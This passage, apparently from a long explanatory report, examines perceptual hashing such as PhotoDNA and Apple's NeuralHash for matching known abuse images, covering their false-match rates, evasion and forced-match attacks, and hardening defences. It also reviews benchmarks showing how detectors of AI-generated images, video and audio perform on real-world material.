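different pairs. A false pair is two clearly different photographs whose codes lie within the threshold. The researchers ran the same test on NeuralHash, a 96-bit fingerprint that Apple announced in 2021 for finding abuse images in iCloud and then withdrew from that purpose. For NeuralHash they counted only identical codes.

| Fingerprint and test | False matches | Different images involved | True near-duplicates missed |
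|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, distance 150 | 1 | 2 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 175 | 32 | 64 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 12 | 24 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred images | 270 | 588 | 47.3% |

Steinebach's 99% and the CelebA result measure different things. Steinebach compressed and resized the pictures himself, while the near-duplicates in CelebA already differed and include photographs of one person in very similar poses. Two such photographs may not be copies, so failing to match them isn't necessarily a mistake. Other pairs may differ by a crop, which Steinebach also found to be PhotoDNA's weak point. The 24.1% is therefore good evidence that PhotoDNA misses many pairs that people would call the same picture, but a poor estimate of how many recompressed copies it misses on a real service.

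Steinebach saw no false pairs below a distance of 200. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their false pair at a distance of 144 as contradicting him, but the two results are compatible because his test was too small to detect errors this rare. His largest search compared 600 photographs with a set of 160,000, or about 96 million pairs. At the rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for distance 175, he would have expected 0.16 false pairs.

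### Three error rates from one experiment

The single false pair at distance 150 can produce three very different error rates, depending on what one divides by.

| Rate | Distance 150 | Distance 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Per comparison of two images | 1 in 19.6 billion | 1 in 610 million |
| Per image, when 197,970 images are compared with one another | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Per image, checked against a list of five million | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 120 |

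If the famous claim of one in 50 billion refers to comparisons, PhotoDNA comes close to it at distance 150. The measured rate is about two and a half times the claimed one, but it is based on a single false pair in 19.6 billion comparisons. Even if the claimed rate were exactly right, a test of this size would find at least one false pair about a third of the time. The result is roughly compatible with any true rate from one in 3.5 billion to one in 770 billion, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. At distance 175, the researchers found 32 false pairs where the claimed rate would produce an average of 0.4, which clearly contradicts the claim.

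The original requirement, however, was about misclassifying "an image". Somebody who uploads a photograph also cares whether it will match anything on the list, not just one particular entry. On this reading, PhotoDNA falls far short of the requirement. If uploads and listed images resembled CelebA, about one innocent photograph in 3,900 would match something on a list of five million at distance 150, and one in 120 at distance 175. To meet the requirement with a list that long, PhotoDNA could make no more than one error in 250 quadrillion comparisons.

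The false-match rate per image also rises with the length of the list. At distance 150, a list of one million would produce a false match for one face image in 19,600, and a list of ten million for one in 1,960. At distance 175, the 32 false pairs involved 64 different photographs, so there is no sign that a few photographs caused most of the errors.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the share of images in a pool that falsely match another image in the same pool. For a pool of 100 million face images, they estimate this share at 0.51% at distance 150 and 16.1% at distance 175. No service looks for abuse by checking its users' photographs against one another, so these percentages would apply to a service only if its list contained about 100 million such faces. The researchers compare such rates directly with one in 50 billion and describe them as many orders of magnitude higher. They are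 right that PhotoDNA would fail the requirement as worded under these conditions, but the size of the gap depends on how many images are in the pool.

### Why faces are difficult

The researchers repeated the test on an equally large set of photographs without people, and neither PhotoDNA nor NeuralHash produced any false matches. Something about faces makes both systems produce similar fingerprints for different pictures.

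An efficient fingerprint would set each bit to 1 for about half of all images and make every bit independent of the others. NeuralHash came close to this on the photographs without people. On faces, 30 of its 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of bits were correlated. Bits that rarely change or are correlated with others do little to tell images apart. The first false match appeared after about 70,000 images, compared with about 280 trillion expected with ideal bits.

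Blurring made this worse, with 61 bits outside the 35% to 65% range in the most heavily blurred set. The researchers included blurring because people who make abuse images may blur faces to hide who they are.

PhotoDNA has a similar problem despite its much longer code. On CelebA faces at distance 150, it produces false pairs about as often as an ideal 34-bit fingerprint would, and at distance 175 about as often as a 29-bit one. Its design suggests that this happens because most CelebA images are frontal portraits, and when PhotoDNA shrinks two of them to 26 by 26 pixels, both have an oval in the middle with dark patches in roughly the same places.

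Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results. A newer version that Apple has shipped on its computers since about the end of 2023 performed no better. These figures don't describe how Apple's planned system would have behaved, because that system would also have accepted near matches, reducing misses but increasing false matches. The plan also required about 30 matches before anybody reviewed an account, which would have filtered out most accidental matches, though not necessarily deliberate attacks.

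The relevance of the face results to PhotoDNA depends on what people upload and what is on the lists. Abuse images often include faces, but many are probably not close, frontal portraits, and a false match requires an uploaded picture that is similar to a listed one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA is narrow and that more than 70% of its images show white people. They asked organisations with access to abuse images to help them run the test on real material, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper.

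### What the companies report

The figures from services are less precise but come from real traffic. They appear in the Commission's 2023 and 2025 reports, the second covering data up to the end of 2024.

| Company and period | What counts as an error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Flagged item that reviewers did not confirm | 18 of 1,576 | 1.14% |
| Google, 2024 | Flagged item that reviewers did not confirm | 10 of 1,834 | 0.54% |
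| Meta, 2022 | Item restored after an appeal | 3,700 of 6.6 million | 0.06% |
| Meta, 2023 | Item restored after an appeal | 11,600 of 3.6 million | 0.32% |
| Meta, 2024 | Item restored after an appeal | 1,800 of 1.5 million | 0.12% |
| X, 2022 | Account reinstated after an appeal | 500 of 501,000 | 0.10% |
| LinkedIn, July to December 2021 | Reviewed file that was not confirmed | 44 of 75 | 59% |

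All of these figures are shares of flagged files or accounts, not of everything the companies scanned. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe Meta's 0.12% as in line with their own estimates, but their percentages are shares of all the images in a pool, so the numbers are similar only by coincidence.

Meta's figure also misses errors that nobody appealed, as YouTube's dispute rate does. Users appealed about 76,900 of Meta's 1.5 million actions in 2024 and won about 2.3% of the time. If the actions that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the error rate would be 2.3% rather than 0.12%. The true rate is probably lower than 2.3%, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Meta did not tell the Commission why it restored the items.

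Reviewers confirmed only 31 of LinkedIn's 75 flagged files, but this isn't evidence that hash matching performed badly, because the figures don't show how many of the 44 rejected files came from matching. Only six of the 31 confirmed files were known abuse images. The other 25 were new, so some other method must have flagged them.

LinkedIn's numbers are more useful for setting an upper limit on the false-match rate. The company processed eight million images and videos from the EU in that period. If all 44 rejected files had been false matches, and reviewers saw everything the software flagged, the rate would have been about one in 180,000. At the rate for celebrity faces and with a list of five million, LinkedIn would have had about 2,000 false matches even at distance 150. The rates calculated from CelebA therefore seem far too high for this service, perhaps because its traffic contains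 fewer portraits, its list was shorter, or its threshold was stricter.

Google's figures also suggest that false matches are rarer than one in 3,900 innocent files. Abuse images are so rare that at that rate nearly all matches would be wrong, unless abuse images were vastly more common on Google's services than on Microsoft's. Google's reviewers confirmed about 99% of the matches. But the figures don't support a rate of one in 50 billion either. At that rate, Google would have had to scan about 500 billion innocent files to get the ten unconfirmed items of 2024, more than 50 times as many files as Microsoft processed worldwide that year. Some of the ten may have been correct matches with wrong entries on the list, or images that reviewers judged differently from whoever listed them. Google also uses matching tools other than PhotoDNA.

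Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate. If its reviewers would have rejected the same 0.54% of matches as Google's did in 2024, the 26,000 abuse items that Microsoft identified would imply roughly 140 wrong flags among 9.6 billion files, or about one in 70 million. That would be about 700 times the famous rate, but still far below one in a million, the strictest rate in the earlier worked example.

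## Apple's NeuralHash: matching when an attacker can study the function

Microsoft shares PhotoDNA only with organisations that sign a confidentiality agreement, according to *Squint Hard Enough* by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues. In August 2021 Apple proposed a matcher that would be less secret, because the fingerprinting would happen on customers' phones. Anybody with an iPhone and enough skill could then study the function.

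### Matching on the phone

Apple planned to check only photographs that customers were uploading to iCloud Photos. Before each upload, the phone would run the picture through NeuralHash, a neural network that produces a 96-bit fingerprint, and compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list of known abuse images. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how cryptography would hide the result of this comparison even from the phone. The phone would upload each photograph with a "safety voucher" containing the encrypted result, the fingerprint and a reduced version of the picture.

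Apple could open the vouchers only if an account had enough matches. The design used threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into many shares and reveals nothing about the key until a set number of them are combined. Apple expected to set this threshold at 30. It could not count an account's matches below the threshold, because phones would sometimes send dummy vouchers. Even above the threshold, Apple could open only the vouchers of matching pictures.

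Apple's servers would then check the reduced pictures with a second, secret fingerprint. A person would review any that still matched and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC. The reviewer could not compare them with the originals, which Apple is not legally allowed to hold. Apple would use only fingerprints that at least two child safety organisations under different governments had each submitted, so a single bad submission, like the Mars rover footage on YouTube, would not have put a fingerprint on the list.

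### One in a trillion

Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. To support this, Apple (2021) compared 100 million photographs that did not show abuse with fingerprints from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches, or one in 33 million. About 500,000 pictures of adult pornography produced none. Apple then assumed a higher rate of one in a million and called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the factor is 33.

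If an account holds *n* photographs, each with an independent chance *p* of a false match, the chance of at least *t* false matches is

$$P(X \ge t)=\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the fingerprint falsely matched one photograph in 1,000, a far higher rate than Apple assumed, a customer with 10,000 photographs would have ten false matches on average, but the chance of 30 or more would be only about one in 4 million. At Apple's assumed rate of one in a million, a customer would need about 5.8 million photographs before the chance of 30 or more false matches reached one in a trillion.

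Apple set the threshold for a photo library larger than any it stored. This helps protect people who take many photographs, who are more likely to cross it through false matches. Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples*, written before Apple published its threshold of 30, illustrates the risk of calibrating for an average user instead. It assumed a threshold of ten and calculated the false-match rate that would give an average user a one-in-a-trillion risk of crossing it. At that rate, a new parent taking 50 photographs a day would have a 6% chance of crossing the threshold within a year.

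The formula also assumes that false matches are independent, but people take many similar photographs. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes Sarah Jamie Lewis, a critic of the plan, who pointed out that one false match in a burst of shots could produce several at once. If the 10,000 photographs came in 1,000 groups of ten, and each group either matched completely or not at all, a rate of one in 1,000 would still give the customer ten false matches on average. However, three matching groups would be enough to reach 30, and the chance of that is about 8%, rather than one in 4 million.

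This is a deliberately extreme case. With the same groups and Apple's assumed rate, the chance would be about one in 6 billion, which is 170 times the promised maximum but still tiny. Apple's claim therefore depends mostly on whether one in a million was a safe rate to assume. Lewis objected in *Revisiting First Impressions* that 100 million photographs was a small sample and that nobody outside Apple knew what they showed. The sample seems large enough, since a true rate of one in a million would have produced about 100 false matches rather than three. The objection about content is stronger, because NeuralHash later performed much worse on faces in the KU Leuven study.

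The account rule also makes the system miss small collections. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) judged the rate of missed pictures to be "moderate" but expected the system to catch nearly anyone who stored many known images. If the system recognised half of all listed pictures, somebody with 100 of them would almost certainly reach 30 matches. Somebody with 40 would have about a one in 900 chance of reaching 30, and somebody with 29 would have none.

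### Extraction and withdrawal

On 18 August 2021, about two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash. Apple had already shipped the function, hidden in iOS 14.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Within hours, somebody else produced two different-looking images with the same fingerprint. A website later showed kitten pictures that all shared the fingerprint of a dog photo.

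Apple replied that this was not the final version and that its second fingerprint would catch such forgeries. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post from the time, argued that the discovery changed little because attackers would eventually obtain the function anyway. It also noted that the second fingerprint would help only if images that fooled NeuralHash rarely fooled both, and suggested that Apple publish figures on the overlap.

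Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022 (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). In a letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, Apple (2023) said it could not implement the plan "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Apple did not mention the forged matches in the letter, but warned that a tool for finding one kind of content could be used to search for political or religious material, and that scanning would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit.

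The withdrawal also had a drawback, since it left iCloud without matching. Apple made fewer than 300 reports to NCMEC in 2025, while Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million, according to Heat Initiative (2026). The companies run different services, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the lack of matching probably explains much of the gap. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse images on iCloud and said that no existing law requires companies to look for them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

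### Evasion and forced matches

An attacker who understands a fingerprint function can alter a listed image so that it no longer matches (evasion). Evasion harms the people in the image, because the record of their abuse keeps circulating. The attacker can also alter an innocent image so that it matches (a forced match). A forced match harms whoever is caught with the image, and many of them could also overwhelm the reviewers.

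Forced matches are more dangerous in encrypted services, where the provider normally can't see users' pictures. Prokos and colleagues consider designs in which a match lets the provider see a file. An attacker who forced matches on a political campaign image, for example, could expose the people sharing it to surveillance, even if a reviewer then recognised the image as lawful.

Educated Guesswork explains that evading a match and forging one exploit opposite properties of a fingerprint. A cryptographic hash is trivial to evade, since any edit changes it, but practically impossible to forge. A fingerprint ignores most small changes, so an evader needs to know which ones matter. But similar pictures get similar codes, so constructing a picture with a chosen code is much easier than with a cryptographic hash.

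Apple had several defences against forced matches. An attacker would have needed a fingerprint from the secret list. They would then have had to get about 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library and past both the second fingerprint check and the reviewer. None of this would have stopped evasion. The only countermeasure Educated Guesswork could suggest was to keep NeuralHash secret, which would have conflicted with Apple's promise that outside researchers could inspect the system.

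PhotoDNA's secrecy has not lasted either. Prokos and colleagues used a leaked copy to produce evasions and forced matches. They also forced matches in Meta's PDQ, whose design is public, though PDQ resisted somewhat better. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) then gave a mathematical description of a function that produced the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The paper's attacks succeeded nearly every time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop, where earlier ones had taken hours on parallel machines. It calls PhotoDNA "unreliable for the detection of illicit content".

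Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks work on the version now in use, according to CyberInsider. PhotoDNA can therefore fairly be called unreliable against a skilled opponent, but Steinebach's compression and resizing tests suggest that it doesn't often miss copies nobody has tried to disguise.

### Are classifiers easier to fool?

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* reports that fingerprint networks were generally harder to fool than classifiers, and attributes the difference to the attackers' different goals. An attacker can evade a classifier by pushing one score across a threshold, but has to change at least 17 bits at once to evade a matcher that accepts codes differing in up to 16 of 96 bits. A matcher that accepts only identical codes lacks this advantage, because changing one bit is enough to evade it.

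A more resistant fingerprint can still be easy to fool, however. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight fingerprints computed by neural networks, with and without a defence they call DualShield. The table shows the average evasion success rate across the eight.

| What the attacker knows | Without DualShield | With DualShield |
|---|---|---|
| The function, the threshold and any defence | 98.6% | 11.8% |
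| Not the inner workings of the function | 20.6% | 1.3% |

Without the defence, hiding the function cut the success rate by about four fifths. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) also found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly resistant to attackers who could not see the function and worked under realistic limits. This is compatible with the 2026 findings on PhotoDNA because Deryck and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how PhotoDNA works.

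### Hardening a fingerprint

DualShield makes evasion harder in two ways. When somebody uploads a picture, the matcher adds random noise to both the upload and the listed original, compares them, repeats this many times and takes the majority result. An attacker has to defeat most of the noisy comparisons rather than a single one. The owner of a picture can also alter it imperceptibly before publishing it, so that later copies need larger changes before they stop matching.

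The repeated comparisons also allow a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share *p* of the noisy comparisons give a match, no change to the upload smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can undo the match, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and *R* is the Euclidean size of the change. With σ = 0.13 and *p* = 99%, *R* is about 0.3, roughly the radius that Sun and colleagues report. That is a very small change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it amounts to about a fifth of one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee therefore covers only invisible changes, and the evidence that DualShield resists larger ones comes from the attack tests.

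DualShield suits a photo agency better than a service looking for abuse images. An agency can alter its photographs before publishing them, but nobody can do that for abuse images already in circulation. The noisy comparisons also need the listed picture itself, and most services receive only its fingerprint. A hotline could perhaps compute fingerprints of many noisy versions in advance.

Another defence is to train the fingerprint network on deliberately attacked pictures until it gives them the right codes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* takes this approach and argues that it makes both evasion and forced matches extremely difficult, even for somebody with full access to the network. But it requires a new fingerprint, so services using PhotoDNA would have to replace it, and the hotlines would have to compute new codes for every image on their lists.

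### What protects matching in practice

Companies that match files on their own servers have mostly relied on secrecy and human review, according to Prokos and colleagues. Forsyth argued that users would never learn from Apple's system whether a picture had matched, so people with abuse images could not find out which ones were safe to upload. This argument weakened considerably once people could run a copy of NeuralHash on their own computers. The hash lists have remained better hidden, but their secrecy mainly hinders forced matches, because somebody evading a matcher already has the image and doesn't need the list.

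Human review is a strong defence against forced matches, because a person can see at once that a picture of a kitten is not an abuse image. It works only for matches that someone checks, and some large companies told the European Commission that they audit only a sample of their hash matches. Review cannot help with evasion, because nobody reviews a picture that the matcher didn't flag.

Matching therefore depends largely on most people not trying to evade it. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple's whole design relied on this, since anyone worried about detection could have turned off iCloud Photos. Companies still find large numbers of known images, which shows that many people share them without disguising them well enough, or at all. Nobody knows how many others succeed, because images that evade the matcher don't appear in the companies' figures. Until now evasion has taken skill as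 well as motive, but an easy tool based on the laptop attacks would remove the need for skill.

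## Detectors of generated images, video and sound

A detector of synthetic media depends on a training set rather than a reference list. The training set is a collection of files that engineers have labelled as real or generated, and many of the detector's failures come from differences between these files and the ones people post.

### What the classifiers learn

To train a detector, engineers feed a neural network files labelled real or generated and adjust the network slightly whenever its score is wrong. They don't specify what it should look for. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, including differences that have nothing to do with AI, such as the JPEG compression that may have helped Singh and colleagues' system on faces.

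*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several traces that image detectors use. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers. The enlargement repeats the same arithmetic at regular intervals, which can leave a faint periodic pattern that appears as peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. It can also leave unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. Other detectors reproduce the picture with an image generator and measure the error, because a generator usually reproduces generated pictures more accurately than photographs.

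A newer approach starts with a large network already trained to describe ordinary pictures. Engineers then train a small classifier on those descriptions, which cover both what a picture shows and its fine texture.

Some video detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others look for errors in motion between frames. Audio detectors analyze the sound wave or its spectrogram, often a few seconds at a time. Larger mistakes, such as impossible lighting or a mouth out of sync with the words, can also reveal a fake.

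### Why the traces fade

Suppose the enlargement has made every second column of pixels slightly too bright. If a website then halves the picture's width by averaging neighbouring columns, every new column combines one bright column with one normal one, and the pattern disappears. JPEG compression does similar damage because it stores fine detail less precisely than large shapes. A screenshot often resizes the picture and compresses it again.

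A detector that looks for traces of enlargement relies on fine detail that fingerprints such as pHash discard. Compression can therefore destroy the evidence that a machine made the picture while leaving its fingerprint intact.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on seven detectors trained on the same pictures. OmniAID, the most resistant of the six existing ones, was 94% accurate on untouched test images and about 71% accurate after JPEG compression at quality 50. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary image processing weakened all six detectors it tested.

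Detectors struggle with the output of a new generator even when nobody has processed the file. The generator may enlarge its pictures differently or build them by another method, leaving traces that were not in the training set, a problem called distribution shift. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 16 detection methods, without retraining them, on 2.6 million images that included the output of 291 generators. The best method was right 75.0% of the time and the worst 37.5%, and none worked consistently well.

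### Material in circulation in 2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected files that people had found suspicious, rather than making their own fakes as researchers had done for years. Most came from posts on X and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that at first served mainly journalists and fact-checkers. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

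The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Their earlier AUCs were close to 1, so these drops left them at about chance. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source detectors that the researchers retrained on 60% of the new material and tested on the rest, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

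The analysts had a large advantage because they could search the web for the original of a suspicious video and compare the two. When an original existed, their task was partly matching. The analysts also supplied the labels, and the researchers inferred their accuracy from the fact that two analysts agreed more than 90% of the time.

The audio results need more caution. When the analysts could not determine from sources whether a recording was fake, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This left out fakes that sounded convincing or that detectors missed, so it probably overstates the accuracy of commercial audio detectors. But people submitted files to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't easily judge them, which makes the collection harder to classify than a random sample of social media.

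### Seven video generators

The most useful recent test of video detectors is *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026). It uses 271 real clips of a single person speaking, for example in a press room, in a studio or on a webcam. Google's Gemini wrote a description of each clip, and seven video generators used the descriptions to make 2,420 fakes. For some fakes, the generator also received the first frame of the real clip. Every clip was silent, five seconds long and the same resolution, and the researchers excluded clips with captions or logos.

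Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on a newer collection of manipulated faces. On fully generated clips, their AUCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.70, and the detector that had scored 0.94 scored 0.50.

This was a hard test for detectors trained on face swaps, because they may look for a seam between a pasted face and the rest of the frame, and a fully generated clip has no such seam. But some detectors did much worse than chance. One called Effort had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, meaning it usually gave real clips higher scores for being fake than it gave the generated ones. It had evidently learned cues that were misleading for this generator. One possible cause is that the real clips, which came from public video collections, had already been compressed more than the fakes.

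Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector, GenD-PE, to find out how much of the failure came from its old training set. They trained it on the press-room clips and the fakes that one open-source generator had made from them, then tested it on the other two settings. The table shows its AUC on the four commercial generators, none of which was used in training.

| Source of the training fakes | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 |
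|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (original training) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The retraining set included only 71 real clips. Even so, retraining on fakes from HunyuanVideo raised the AUC above 0.9 on three of the four commercial generators. This is good evidence that much of the failure came from the detectors' old training data rather than from a lack of traces in modern video.

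The improvement is also unpredictable. Training on HunyuanVideo's fakes didn't help the detector with Kling's, and training on LTX's made it worse on three of the four generators. Even training on Alibaba's Wan 2.2 didn't help it detect fakes from Wan 2.6, a later model from the same company. An engineer choosing a training generator before seeing the newer fakes would have had no obvious way to know that HunyuanVideo was the right choice.

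### How well people do

Shykula and colleagues also asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge the clips. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24.0% of the real clips for fakes. The paper calls the first figure barely above chance, but somebody guessing at random would have called real and fake clips fake equally often. If real and fake clips were equally common, the volunteers would have been right about 64% of the time. Before retraining, GenD-PE was almost exactly as accurate at the threshold where its two error rates were equal.

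Volunteers seemed to be guessing about the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real clip. They called these clips fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake. Several detectors distinguished these clips from real ones relatively well, with AUCs of about 0.8. In contrast, volunteers caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips, while most of the detectors ranked them as less suspicious than real ones. People and detectors were clearly using different evidence, so a detector may miss a fake that looks obvious to a person.

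Studies of still images also report low accuracy:

- Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that American adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.
- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also arrived at 54%, but this was the accuracy on real and generated pictures together. The 165 participants judged pictures chosen to be difficult.
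- Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, counted 62% correct answers among about 287,000 judgments in a Microsoft online quiz.

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies chose their pictures differently. The fall from 71% to 54% is the most informative, since it compares older generators with newer ones. At this level of accuracy, a moderator who sees only the flagged picture can do little to correct a detector's mistakes.

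### Pictures attached to false claims

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested image detectors on pictures that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims about the news. They searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media, and kept a picture only if a human reviewer found evidence that AI had generated or edited it, such as an admission by its creator or a published investigation. They did not use AI-image detectors to choose the pictures. The benchmark has 600 of these pictures and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

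The researchers tested three kinds of detector. Visual detectors are classifiers like those described so far. Forensic specialists are language models that can read images and have been adapted to find fakes. General-purpose models, such as Gemini, received only the picture and a request to judge it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine photographs the detector accepts, so guessing gives 50%.

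| Kind of detector | Number tested | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 66.6% |
| Forensic specialists | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 67.7% |
| General-purpose models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 79.2% |

All ten visual detectors did worse on this benchmark than their own averages on eight others. The most striking case is PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained themselves. Its balanced accuracy averaged 95.0% on the other benchmarks but was 60.6% on this one, where it missed more than three quarters of the fakes. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.57.

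Some of the fakes change only a small part of a genuine photograph. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a storefront and submitted the edited version as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original as genuine and flagged the edit. For 17 of the 20 edits that the researchers could pair with an original, most detectors accepted both pictures.

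A matcher could help here if its list contained the original. Removing two vehicles changes little of the picture, so many fingerprints would probably still match, and a reviewer could then see what was missing. The match wouldn't show which version was genuine, but it would pair the two, as reporters did by hand to expose several of these edits.

### Why general-purpose models did better

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, detecting 60.0% of the fakes with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. General-purpose models can use knowledge about the world as well as traces in the pixels. For example, Kimi K3 correctly labelled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, citing the fact that the real sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 labelled the same picture as real, citing its plausible lighting and terrain.

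Yu and colleagues tested detection on 126 fakes, both as they appeared online and cropped to exclude the surrounding text. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average detection rate by 5 points and lowered that of the general-purpose models by 12.8. The general-purpose models' rate fell by 44.8 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and text about the claim. It did not fall on posts where cropping removed neither.

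Part of their advantage therefore came from reading labels and captions, which a forger can leave out. Their training data may also have included some of the fakes, or articles debunking them. If so, they were recognizing known fakes, much as a matcher does, and would do worse on new ones. But even on the cropped pictures, they detected more fakes on average than the visual detectors, with fewer false alarms.

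The benchmark overstates how badly detectors would do on AI images in general. Fact-checkers tend to investigate pictures that have fooled people, and openly generated art would be easier to detect. The benchmark's genuine photographs come mostly from news organisations, so its false-positive rates may not apply to family snapshots that have passed through several messaging apps.

### A detector that transfers well

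Guo and colleagues published much better results in November 2026. They trained their detector, PE-SMP, on photographs and on pictures from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested it on seven benchmarks. On four collections of images from social media and online art communities, its accuracy was between 95.0% and 98.3%. Other detectors trained on the same pictures mostly scored between 46% and 75%.

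PE-SMP uses Perception Encoder, a large vision network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The researchers noticed that the lists for generated pictures differed from those for photographs in a partly consistent direction, whatever the pictures showed. The rest depended on the subject, and was more similar for two kinds of bird than for a bird and a car. PE-SMP therefore sorts pictures into 16 loose groups by content and keeps two reference points in each, one for real pictures and one for fakes. It scores a new picture by whether its list is closer to the real or the fake points, giving most weight to the groups the picture resembles.

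The reference points improve the ranking of real and fake pictures only slightly, since a simple classifier using the same network ranked them almost as well. But the classifier's threshold was in the wrong place, so it flagged 22.7% of genuine photographs. PE-SMP flagged 3.6% and still caught 98% of the fakes. After a distribution shift, a detector can evidently keep most of its ability to rank pictures and still make many errors because its old threshold no longer fits.

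The same sensitivity calls for some caution about the headline figures. With 64 groups instead of 16, accuracy on one of the four online collections fell from 96% to 74%, though the ranking barely changed. Sixteen was the best of the four values tried on that collection. If the researchers chose it for that reason, the 96% is somewhat inflated, though this would not explain the good results on the other benchmarks.

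PE-SMP was also more robust to processing than the other detectors. After JPEG compression at quality 50, its accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 71% for OmniAID. So some networks can still find traces of generation after a website compresses a picture.

### New generators and rare fakes

PE-SMP learned from a generator released in 2022, yet had an accuracy of 99.7% on pictures from ten more recent generators and 96.0% on a collection from nine recent commercial and open-source ones. The second collection dates from late 2025, so it probably contains nothing from generators released in 2026. Good results on many unfamiliar generators make success on the next one more likely, but the next one may still be as hard to detect as Kling.

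Yu and colleagues did not test PE-SMP, so its accuracy on their news pictures is unknown. PE-518, which uses a smaller version of the same Perception Encoder, had also done very well on collections of images from the internet, with a balanced accuracy between 91% and 99% on four of them, though it had trained on part of one. PE-SMP differs enough from PE-518 that it might do much better on the news pictures, but its weaknesses elsewhere suggest it would have some difficulty. In another test, where its training fakes came from an older generator, its accuracy was only 67% on images that software had restored from real ones. Those images keep the content of the original and differ mostly in individual pixels, like some of the AI-enhanced photographs in the news benchmark.

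Even if PE-SMP performed equally well everywhere, it would be of little use where generated pictures are rare. In the earlier example of a million uploads containing 100 targets, it would catch 98 of the targets and wrongly flag about 36,000 photographs, so about one flag in 370 would be correct. If 1% of uploads were generated, 22% of its flags would be correct, rising to 96% if half were generated.

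Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. Gemini missed 40% of the fakes in the news benchmark, but a flag from it multiplied the odds that a picture was fake by 38, compared with 27 for PE-SMP on its own benchmarks. The two were tested on different pictures, so these figures don't establish that Gemini is the better detector, but they do show that where fakes are rare, a detector that misses many of them may give more trustworthy flags than one with much higher accuracy.

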